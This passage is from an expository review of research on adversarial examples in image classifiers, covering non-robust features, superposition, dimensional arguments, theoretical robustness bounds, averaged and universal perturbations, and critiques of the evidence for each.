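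In their own experiments, Jetley and colleagues looked for the directions in which a network's decision boundary curves most strongly, averaged over many pictures. Moving a picture along one of these directions pushed it into a particular class, almost regardless of what it showed. For example, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made one network classify it as a frog. According to Jetley and colleagues, networks also rely on these directions to classify ordinary pictures, so suppressing them reduces accuracy. This is a more serious problem than a boundary tilted only toward useless directions, because a network could ignore those directions without losing accuracy.

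### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

If the vulnerable directions help with classification, they must carry information about the classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) bases its explanation on this idea. It argues that pictures contain patterns that predict the label well, but that people don't perceive and a small perturbation can reverse. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them.

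Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives their definitions. A feature is a function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, it is useful if y·f(x) is large on average. Its robust usefulness is the same average after the worst allowed perturbation,

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ].

A feature's usefulness can differ greatly from its robust usefulness, as a constructed example from Fawzi and colleagues shows. Each picture is 5 by 5 pixels and contains one line that is brighter than its background by 1. The line is vertical on a background of 0.02 in one class and horizontal on a background of −0.02 in the other. Total brightness and the direction of the line therefore each predict the class perfectly. Scaled as the definition requires, the brightness feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the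 other, so its usefulness is 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by 8/255, or about 0.031, can reverse the sign of the background value. The feature's robust usefulness is then (0.02 − 0.031)/0.02, or about −0.57, so under attack it predicts the wrong class. The direction of the line still predicts the right class, because a change of 0.031 is too small to hide a difference of 1.

### The relabeling experiment

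In photographs, nobody knows the features in advance, so Ilyas and colleagues designed an experiment to test for non-robust features indirectly.

1. Train a network on correctly labeled pictures.
2. For each training picture that it labels correctly, pick a target class at random.
3. Run a targeted attack, so that a small perturbation makes the network answer with the target class.
4. Store the attacked picture with the target class as its label. A picture that still plainly shows a horse might now have the label "ship".
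5. Train a new network from scratch on these relabeled pictures alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unattacked pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with random labels, yet the new network performs far better than chance. It could not have learned anything useful from meaningless noise that happened to change the first network's answers, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class. This would also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar pictures can learn the same fragile patterns.

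In a harder version of the experiment, the target depends on the original class, so every horse is labeled "ship". The visible shape of a horse then predicts "ship" during training, and a network that learns this rule will be wrong on ordinary test pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the experiment and reports that networks learn the non-robust features even when the visible ones indicate a different class.

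Ilyas and colleagues also ran the test in the opposite direction, building a training set from the internal representations of a robust network (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*). Networks trained on this set seemed to gain some robustness, although robustness had not been a training goal.

### What the replies changed

A targeted attack could also add faint traces of features that people do use, such as a ship's outline, and the new network might learn from these. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this for the version with random targets and attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to robust features. This is a lower bound, so it doesn't show how much of the remainder comes from non-robust features. This leakage makes the experiment a weaker measurement of how predictive non-robust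 features are, but the experiment is still evidence that they exist. The harder version is less open to the objection because its visible features mislead the network.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a different objection, about the experiment's scope. He constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier and do not reflect any pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* likewise separates perturbations that add or remove data features from "adversarial bugs", which it attributes to blind spots in one set of weights. The relabeling experiment shows that at least some perturbations carry real information about classes, but it cannot show that all successful ones do. Because both kinds can exist in the same network, a defense that removed every non-robust feature could still leave the bugs.

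### Non-robust features in medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabeling experiment on five medical image collections, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and perturbations of at most 4/255, found with 100 steps of PGD. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. Training only on relabeled pictures gave 59.24% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, compared with 50%. Because Mouton and colleagues chose targets at random, some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described.

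They also trained networks with TRADES to discourage the use of non-robust features, and tested all the networks on images with artificial blur, noise, compression and similar damage.

| Collection | Training | Ordinary test pictures | Damaged test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | TRADES | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
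| Retinal scans | TRADES | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five collections, TRADES lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2 to 12 percentage points but raised it on damaged pictures in every collection except the chest X-rays. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary networks kept almost no accuracy, while the TRADES networks kept between 57% and 74%. These results fit the idea that non-robust features are useful on familiar data and unreliable elsewhere, though adversarial training may also change other things about a network. Mouton and colleagues note that they tested only small pictures, one type of convolutional network and artificial damage, and that training on damaged pictures might have narrowed the gap.

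### Superposition

Two papers from 2025 trace the problem to how networks store features. A layer with 500 numbers can have only 500 perpendicular directions, but it may need to represent many thousands of features. It can do so if the features' directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference.

Suppose a "dog" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 1,000 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.02 raises the reading for "dog" by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1, although none of the 1,000 changes noticeably. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear explanation, but here the overlaps between features explain where the weights come from. Training leaves many small overlaps in place because they rarely add up in natural pictures.

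Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In small artificial models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. Reduced superposition could be one of the many effects of adversarial training without being what makes the network robust. Testing this would require reducing superposition directly in a real image classifier and measuring whether robust accuracy rises.

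It is also unclear how much interference survives inside a network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) treats it as an open question whether networks suppress interference through their nonlinear steps or use it constructively. Superposition and non-robust features are compatible explanations, because a pattern that predicts the label can also share its direction with other patterns, but they suggest different remedies. Removing fragile patterns from the training data would not help much if the network still had to fit too many robust ones into the same layer.

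### How much of the input space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. For "cat", this is every possible picture that the network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence. Most of these pictures look nothing like a cat. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this set is so large that every picture lies close to it, so an attacker needs only a small perturbation to move any picture into it.

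Nobody can list the whole set, so they collect samples from it.

1. Start from a picture of pure noise, with every color value drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the network's confidence in the chosen class.
3. Move the picture along this gradient and reset any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat until the confidence exceeds 90%, then keep the picture.

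They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. The covariance matrix of the samples has one eigenvalue λⱼ for each of 3,072 perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The participation ratio combines them into an effective number of dimensions:

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, d is 10. If the data vary in only two directions, with variances 9 and 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one of them.

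The participation ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of one class. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbors, gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural pictures. On ImageNet, a standard network has more than 130,000 effective dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, has more than 135,000, and the number is about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

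The network's confidence is continuous, so a picture with more than 90% confidence stays above 90% after any sufficiently small change. The set of such pictures therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, including the most robust ones. The participation ratio instead describes how the samples are spread, which depends partly on the sampling procedure. Every sample starts as independent noise, which already varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions, and if a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the sample is still nearly that noise. A ratio of 3,060 thus mainly indicates that pictures the network confidently classifies as cats lie close to almost any noise picture. This makes the ratio closer to a measurement of distance than to a separate measurement of the set's size.

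### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to connect the two. They represent the class by an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, place its center at random, and ask how far a random picture is from it. The expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. The other term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own dimensions if the picture lies beyond its surface.

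For D = 3,072, a low-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 500. Salvatore and colleagues report that this falls to about 50 at full dimension, although their formula gives about 11 for the radii they chose, which are spread evenly between 6 and 30. A benchmark attack that changes every color value by 8/255 has a squared length of only 3.0, too small to cover either distance. In this model, a class gets closer as its dimension rises, but not close enough to explain why perturbations as small as 8/255 succeed.

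### Testing the idea on 18 networks

If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and random pictures should lie farther from those sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%, and both predictions held. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still about 25 times the value for natural pictures. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. Squared distances from noise were close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural pictures followed the same order and were slightly shorter.

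These are correlations, but Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch in dimension the fundamental reason for adversarial examples. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension. They became robust in other ways, and the dimension fell too. Adversarial training may well produce both the robustness and the lower dimension, since a network that resists small changes to photographs probably also resists small changes to noise.

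Differences in confidence could also explain some of the correlation between dimension and robust accuracy. Robust networks typically give their correct answers on CIFAR-10 with 60–70% confidence, while standard networks often exceed 95%. A robust network therefore reaches the 90% threshold much less easily, and the search has to move farther from its noisy starting point. Dividing a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 would also shrink the set measured at 90%, but would leave true robust accuracy unchanged. A causal test would involve lowering the dimension directly, keeping confidence comparable, and checking whether robust accuracy improves.

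Even so, the results challenge one reading of the non-robust feature explanation. Salvatore and colleagues argue that if robust networks merely ignored certain features, there would be no reason for the entire set to contract as much as it does.

### Limits for simple classifiers

All these explanations leave open whether a better classifier could avoid the problem. Several theorems set limits on robustness, but none shows that a classifier of photographs must fail at the perturbation sizes used in practice. People also label most attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so robustness at 8/255 is probably possible in principle.

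The 2015 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues covers two classes and linear classifiers. When the classes are equally common and the classifier adds no constant to its score, the average ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is at most

½ ‖m₁ − m₂‖₂ + 2MR.

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average pictures of the two classes, M is the largest possible length of a picture, and R is the classifier's error rate. If the average pictures are nearly the same and the classifier makes few errors, it must be fragile, however it was trained. The average photographs of two classes tend to be close because objects such as cats appear in many positions and colors, and these differences cancel out.

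In the example with lines, the average pictures are 0.2 apart, so no error-free linear classifier can have an average distance above 0.1. A perturbation of that length changes each pixel by 0.02, or about 5/255, which is well within practical budgets. The perturbations in the experiment on 4s and 5s were also small. The linear classifier's 0.08 is 8% of a picture's length. For comparison, changing every color value of a mid-gray picture by 8/255 is a perturbation of about 6% of that picture's length.

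More flexible classifiers can escape this limit. For lines in 2-by-2-pixel images, Fawzi and colleagues give a quadratic classifier that multiplies neighboring pixels to detect the line's direction. It makes no errors, and the average distance to its boundary is 0.71 however small the difference in brightness. On 4s and 5s, their most flexible classifier had the lowest error rate (0.5%) and needed the largest average perturbation to change its answer (0.32). They also prove a similar limit for quadratic classifiers, which depends on how pairs of pixels vary together and is looser when the classes differ in how those pairs vary.

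Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are fragile because they are not flexible enough for the task. This explanation fits their examples but is less convincing for deep networks. A standard CIFAR-10 network is flexible enough to classify ordinary pictures accurately, yet it has no robust accuracy. Flexibility makes robustness possible, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce it.

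### A bound for every image classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, dropped the restriction to simple classifiers. Their theorem holds for any rule that assigns labels to pictures, including rules that no network could compute. It covers pictures of n by n pixels with h color channels, and any class that contains at most half of all such pictures. For any positive c, less than a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the pictures in that class keep their label under every change to 2 + c·n·√h color values.

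The proof treats pictures as points and connects two of them if they differ in a single color value. In this network, a set grows very quickly when its neighbors are added. For c ≈ 1.63 and CIFAR-sized pictures, the share is 1% and the number of changes is 92. If 1% of a class could withstand any 92 changes, every picture within 92 changes of that 1% would also belong to the class. But adding all those neighbors would make the set more than a hundred times larger, and so larger than the class itself, which is impossible. Most pictures in a high-dimensional set therefore lie near its edge.

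Dai and Gifford also derive bounds for other norms. The table uses their formulas to show how large a perturbation is enough to change the label of more than 99% of the images in a class, for standard image sizes with 8-bit colors. The last column gives the length of a perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget.

| Picture size | Color values | Enough changed values | Enough ℓ2 length | ℓ2 length of a benchmark perturbation |
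|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 92 | 3.7 | 1.7 (budget 8/255) |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 633 | 6.3 | 6.1 (budget 4/255) |

The number of changed values is small, but each may change by its full range, which no practical ℓ∞ budget permits. In ℓ2, the bound for CIFAR-10 is more than twice the length of a full benchmark perturbation and about seven times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, the bound nearly matches the length of a full benchmark perturbation, but a perturbation of length 6.3 may change some values by far more than 4/255. In ℓ∞, the bound approaches 1, the full range of a color value. A change of that size can turn any picture into any other, so the theorem doesn't limit the robustness achievable on the main benchmark.

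The theorem also doesn't show that photographs are vulnerable, because its 99% refers to all possible arrays of pixels in a class, and nearly all of these look like static. Photographs are such a tiny fraction that they could all belong to the robust 1%. Dai and Gifford stress that the theorem applies to people too. If a person labels meaningful pictures and leaves static unlabeled, small changes must be able to turn most of the labeled pictures into unlabeled ones. Dai and Gifford compare this with line drawings, in which a few strokes are enough to add meaning.

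Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension lets small perturbations change a classifier's answer, but they object to arguments based on the dimension of the input space, which nobody can change. The effective dimension of a network's classes varies from network to network, so better training might reduce it.

### The cost in data and accuracy

Even if robustness is possible, it may require more data. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. As Salvatore and colleagues summarize the result, robust learning in this model needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as √d, far more than ordinary learning needs. Photographs do not form Gaussian clouds, so the result is not a prediction for real pictures, and the model's perturbations have no direct equivalent in units of 1/255. The theorem does not rule out robustness,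 and it is consistent with the large gains from synthetic training pictures.

Robustness may also reduce ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. In a problem of this kind, suppose one strong feature indicates the correct class 95% of the time, and each of 3,072 weak features averages +0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other, with random variation of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of all of them identifies the class about 98.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.08 toward the other class swaps the averages, and the accuracy of the sum drops to about 1.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but its ordinary accuracy is 3.7 points lower than that of the sum.

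The perturbation in this example is as small as those used in practice. It shifts each feature by 0.08 standard deviations, while the usual change of 8/255 is about 0.11 standard deviations for color values spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the example was designed to have thousands of independent weak features, and nobody has shown that photographs do. TRADES lowered accuracy on clean medical pictures by 2 to 12 points, which suggests a similar trade-off, though the current CIFAR-10 leader is only about one point less accurate on clean pictures than the leaderboard's standard network.

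Nakkiran made the trade-off more exact for linear classifiers on another constructed problem. On that problem, the ordinary error rate raised to some power γ, plus the error rate under attack, is always at least 1. If γ were ½, an ordinary error rate of 1% would mean an error rate of at least 90% under attack. He argued that the trade-off comes from the simplicity of the classifiers and that robustness itself does not require it.

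### What sufficiently flexible classifiers could achieve

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, support this view with a theorem about classifiers whose boundaries can take any shape. For two classes, they compare the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors without an attack by choosing the more likely class at every point, with the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack with budget ε. They measure how far apart the two boundaries can be using the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that either classifier's region for a class extends beyond the other's.

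They prove that this distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The theorem holds for every norm, including ℓ∞ and ℓ2. It assumes that class probabilities vary continuously and that one class clearly becomes more likely than the other as one moves away from the boundary. Two of them had earlier proved a bound proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, that expression equals 0.999, so the earlier bound gave almost no information about real pictures.

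The new bound has the right form, but its constant can make it uninformative at practical image sizes. For smooth boundaries, the constant typically grows in proportion to the dimension d. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the product d·ε is about 96, while any two images are at most 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. Unless the remaining factor, which depends on the data, is below about 0.01, the bound doesn't restrict where the robust boundary can be. It is most informative for perturbation budgets much smaller than those used in the benchmarks.

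The theorem also limits how far the boundary moves, but not the loss of accuracy, because a small shift can affect many pictures if they are crowded near the boundary. It does not guarantee high robust accuracy either, because the best classifier under attack may still fail often if the classes lie close together.

Morris and colleagues extend the result to training on a finite sample, but the number of examples their proof requires grows as ε^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even C = 1.5 gives more than 10^6,900 examples. The proof shows only that this many are sufficient, so fewer might be enough, and real images have far more structure than the theorem assumes. Still, the theorem gives no method for finding a robust classifier from a realistic number of images.

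## Do perturbations contain hidden parts of the image?

A perturbation made against an ordinary network usually looks like colored static, even when amplified enough to see clearly. This fits the idea of non-robust features, patterns that networks use but people don't perceive. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* that the static also contains hidden features people can recognize, such as a faint negative of the attacked object.

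People label training pictures by features they can see, so an accurate network probably relies on some of those features, and a perturbation that fools it probably alters them. Menn and colleagues suggest that these features are hard to see in the perturbation because the network's gradients are noisy and because each network learns only part of the useful information, so its perturbation alters only part of the object. If the noise and the missing parts differ from network to network, averaging many networks' perturbations of the same picture should cancel the noise and fill in the missing parts.

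### Averaging over 270 networks

Their formula for the averaged perturbation of a picture x is

V(x) = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ),

where Vᵢ is the perturbation that an attack finds against network i, Nᵢⱼ is random Gaussian noise, m is the number of networks and n is the number of noisy copies of the picture. The ImageNet experiment went as follows.

1. Take 200 pictures, ten from each of 20 classes, such as tree frog, great white shark, ambulance and pizza.
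2. Make ten copies of a picture for each of 270 networks and add slight noise to every copy, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.05 depending on the attack.
3. Attack each copy on its network, which gives 2,700 perturbations per picture.
4. Average them into one.
5. To display the result of an untargeted attack, multiply it by −1 and rescale it to the brightness and contrast of a typical ImageNet picture.

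Menn and colleagues used three gradient-based attacks: the basic iterative method (BIM), Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. BIM is PGD without the random start, and they gave it a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. Carlini–Wagner searches for a small perturbation without a fixed budget. They used four other networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BN-Inception, only for testing. For comparison, they also made ordinary perturbations against ResNet-50 alone.

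They skipped the usual step of clipping color values to the range from 0 to 1 because it would have spoiled the experiment. With clipping, a value already at 1 cannot rise, so the perturbation is zero or negative wherever the picture is brightest. Multiplying the perturbation by −1 makes those places look bright again, so the picture shows through whether or not the attack made use of it.

### Masking and generation

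The averaged perturbations from untargeted attacks looked like the attacked pictures with light and dark reversed, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. The average for a shark shows the shark's contour, and the average for a tree frog shows a frog. DenseNet-121 classified the original frog picture correctly with 87.5% confidence. After the averaged perturbation was added, which amounts to subtracting a faint image of the frog, the model classified the picture as "African chameleon" with 81.0% confidence.

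Targeted attacks showed a generation effect, in which the perturbation adds features of the target class. When the picture was a hen and the target was "cock", the averaged perturbation made the crest larger and redder, added a green patch below the head and brightened the feathers. When the picture was a Siamese cat and the target was "tiger", the cat got orange fur, stronger stripes and orange eyes. Menn and colleagues magnified these perturbations for display until the largest change was half the full color range, so an actual attack would look much subtler.

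The generation effect is also harder to find. Turning a hen into a cock takes roughly the same changes on every network, but there are many ways to turn a car into a snake, so different networks add different features and averaging cancels them. The evidence for the generation effect on photographs consists of a few such pictures, with no test of whether people can name what was added.

### Why subtracting an object lowers its score

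A linear score shows why masking works. Suppose the score for the correct class is w·x, and an object covers 1,000 color values, each 0.2 lighter or darker than its surroundings. Every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. At 600 of the values, the weight is positive if the object is lighter there and negative if it is darker. At the other 400, the signs are reversed. The object then adds 0.2 × 0.01 × (600 − 400) = 0.4 to the score. An attacker who moves every value 0.02 toward the surroundings removes a tenth of the object's contrast and so a tenth of its contribution, or 0.04.

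The best perturbation with the same budget moves each value against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.2, five times as much as subtracting the object does. It agrees with the negative of the object at only 600 of the 1,000 values, so a person would see mostly noise.

### Who can recognize the averages?

Menn and colleagues divided the 200 averaged BIM perturbations into four sets. Twelve people labeled the perturbations in each set by choosing from the 20 classes, without seeing the pictures. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores in each set, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

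For the other comparisons they used VGG-16 in place of people, and counted its highest score among the same 20 classes as its answer.

| Attack | Single-network perturbations | Averaged perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% |

VGG-16 was thus at chance on single-network perturbations. People did much better than VGG-16 on the averaged perturbations, so they might have recognized something in some of the single-network ones, but nobody tested this.

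Using 20 very different classes probably made the human test easier. A round outline with little detail already favors "pizza" or "baseball" over "ambulance". *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined a 2019 experiment in which most participants picked a network's label for seemingly meaningless images more often than chance. It found that people and networks agreed only weakly and that the agreement depended heavily on the design of the test. Those images were not perturbations of photographs, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Still, 80.7% measures how well people choose from a short list, and they might do worse if they had to name the object unaided.

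The results were similar on CIFAR-10, where test networks correctly labeled 9–10% of single-network perturbations and 21–63% of averaged ones, depending on the attack. Some of this accuracy may be an artifact of how the networks label unfamiliar inputs. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reported that the same four test networks almost always label pure noise as "cat" or "bird". It also noted that test networks recognized cat perturbations in which people could hardly make out a cat. A network that defaults to "cat" when an input has no familiar features gets every cat perturbation right, but this could add at most about ten percentage points to its accuracy, since cats are one of ten classes.

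Averaging was less necessary for handwritten digits. A test network correctly labeled 17–18% of single-network perturbations from BIM and DeepFool, where guessing would get 10%. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, it correctly labeled 46% of single-network perturbations and 44% of averaged ones. A perturbation from one ordinary network can therefore contain recognizable content, at least when the images are very simple.

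### How well the averages fool networks

Menn and colleagues then checked that the averages still worked as attacks. They changed each value to +0.02 or −0.02, keeping its sign, so that all perturbations were equally large. On average, the four test networks labeled 81.8% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 63.3% with single-network BIM perturbations and to 13.2% with averaged ones. With random changes of +0.02 or −0.02, accuracy was 82.0%.

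The 63.3% is misleading on its own because it leaves out ResNet-50, the network the single-network perturbations were made for. The table below separates ResNet-50 from the other three networks.

| Perturbation | Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Average of the other three networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| BIM, ResNet-50 only | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| BIM, averaged | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ResNet-50 only | 7.0% | 77.0% |
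| Carlini–Wagner, averaged | 18.5% | 19.7% |
| DeepFool, ResNet-50 only | 4.5% | 68.3% |
| DeepFool, averaged | 14.0% | 15.2% |

All three single-network attacks were more effective than their averaged versions on the attacked network, although VGG-16 recognized nothing in the single-network perturbations. The averaged versions were much more effective on networks that the attacker had not used. Recognizable content is thus associated with transfer to other networks, but a perturbation doesn't seem to need it to fool the network it was made for.

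### The object and the background

Menn and colleagues next tried to show that the recognizable part of a perturbation causes the errors. Recognizable features are hard to mark exactly, so they used the object's outline as a stand-in. They split each averaged perturbation into a part inside the object and a part outside, using hand-drawn outlines from the ImageNet-S dataset, and applied the two parts separately at a strength of 0.02.

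The object part alone lowered average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The background part alone lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background covered slightly more than half of the picture area. Increasing the strength made the background part only slightly more effective. In a version without added noise, accuracy with the background part leveled off at 61–67% as the strength rose to 0.1, while the object part lowered accuracy to 11.3%.

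These results show that the averaged perturbations have their effect mainly on the object, but not that the effect comes from anything recognizable. The area inside an object's outline also contains fur, scales and fine texture, and a frog's non-robust features could well lie on the frog. The background matters too, since the complete averages lowered accuracy to between 13% and 20%, well below the accuracy with the object part alone. The background part came from an attack on the whole image, so we can't infer from it how well an attack optimized for the background would do.

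### What averaging hides

Averaging the perturbations of many networks preserves what they have in common, even if this is a small part of each one. In the linear example, suppose that 270 networks each have 400 weights that do not match the object, at random places that differ between networks. The averaged perturbation then moves each color value by about 0.004 toward its surroundings, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0012, so the object is easy to see. A single perturbation contains the same shift of 0.004, but its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.02.

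This noise helps the attacker because it fits the weights of the attacked network. The single-network perturbation lowers that network's score by 0.2, of which the shared part contributes 0.008 and the noise 0.192. On another network, the noise has no effect on average, so the same perturbation lowers the score by only 0.008. The average, with every value set to the full 0.02, lowers the score by 0.04 on any of these networks. This reproduces the pattern in the table, where single-network perturbations work better on their own network and averages work better on every other network.

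Real networks are not linear, and the example was constructed to make the shared part small. But the example shows that the measurements are compatible with recognizable content having very little effect in an ordinary attack on one network. In 2022, Menn and colleagues called recognizable information the "key conspirator" in a network's mistakes. In the 2023 version, they still treat it as a key factor but acknowledge that the experiments don't rule out others.

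### Two controls and a missing experiment

To test whether the added noise had produced the shapes, Menn and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, averaging only 270 perturbations per picture. The objects were fainter but still visible. The object part alone lowered accuracy to 33–39%, and the background part alone lowered it to 65–70%, much as before.

They also measured how similar the perturbations from different attacks were, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for perturbations in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Inside the outlines, the similarity was 0.13–0.31 for single-network perturbations, 0.40–0.58 for averages without added noise and 0.43–0.64 for averages with it. Different attacks therefore find some of the same changes. This rise would be expected if averaging keeps a part that the perturbations share and removes their noise, whether or not people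 can recognize the shared part.

As another control, Menn and colleagues used two attacks that search at random and never compute a gradient. Square Attack changes square patches and keeps the changes that help. The second was a one-pixel attack, extended here to three pixels. Both needed far more computing, so the samples were small. Square Attack ran on 40 pictures, with about 27,000 perturbations and five hours for each, and the one-pixel attack ran on ten, with 80 hours for each. The averages again showed the objects, so the shapes are not an artifact of gradients.

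Neither control removes the averaging over networks, so neither shows how much the recognizable part contributes to a single attack. One could measure this by attacking a network outside the set of 270 and splitting the perturbation into the part that points in the direction of the averaged perturbation and the remainder. One would check that people can recognize only the first part, then apply each part separately at its original strength. If the attack fails without the recognizable part, Menn and colleagues are right about ordinary attacks. If the remainder still fools the attacked network but no longer transfers to others, the recognizable part explains only transfer. Removing a random part of equal size instead would show whether any drop in the attack's success comes from the missing content or just from the smaller perturbation.

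No independent group appears to have repeated the naming test, and the older view remains common. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes pixel perturbations as "typically uninterpretable". In the nearest recent result, *StyleAT* (2026) looked for the main directions in many attacks on a face recognition network and found changes that people can name, such as older or younger skin, different lighting and a turned head. But these attacks changed a compact description that a generator uses to draw the face, so their effects were likely to be recognizable anyway.

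### Universal perturbations

One can also average over pictures instead of networks. A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes a network's answer on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that very small ones exist and carry over well to other networks. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), their explanation was that decision boundaries curve strongly in the same directions around many different pictures, so one perturbation can cross all of them.

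A perturbation that has to work on every picture can't subtract the object from each one. If it contains anything recognizable, this should be features of the class it pushes the network toward. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz et al., 2020) tested this by giving a network the picture alone, the perturbation alone, and their sum, then correlating the complete lists of class scores. In a simple case with two photographs added together, the scores for the sum correlated at 0.88 with the first photograph's scores and at 0.19 with the second's, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label.

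When a universal perturbation with the target "sea lion" was added to a picture, the network's scores for the sum followed its scores for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with its scores for the picture alone. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the perturbation contains features of its own and that the picture acts as noise. They could therefore make targeted universal perturbations without the network's training data, using unrelated pictures as the background.

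By contrast, when a perturbation was made for one picture, the scores for the picture plus the perturbation followed those for the picture alone, and the perturbation on its own had about as little influence as random noise. Zhang and colleagues inferred that such a perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with the picture. This doesn't count against masking, because the negative of an object masks something only where the object is present. But it suggests that an ordinary targeted perturbation contains no separate image of the target that a network could recognize.

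*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that perturbations made for individual pictures point in directions similar to that of the perturbation made for their whole class. This agrees with Jetley and colleagues' finding that certain directions push almost any picture into a particular class.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports visible patterns, such as dog and cat heads, birds, and outlines of cars, in targeted universal perturbations made with PGD for ten broad ImageNet classes. To check whether the network responded to these patterns, Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels out of a perturbation and tested each one alone. The patches that fooled the network most often also looked most like the target class. The universal perturbations still had some effect when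 shifted sideways or up, while perturbations made for a single image did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

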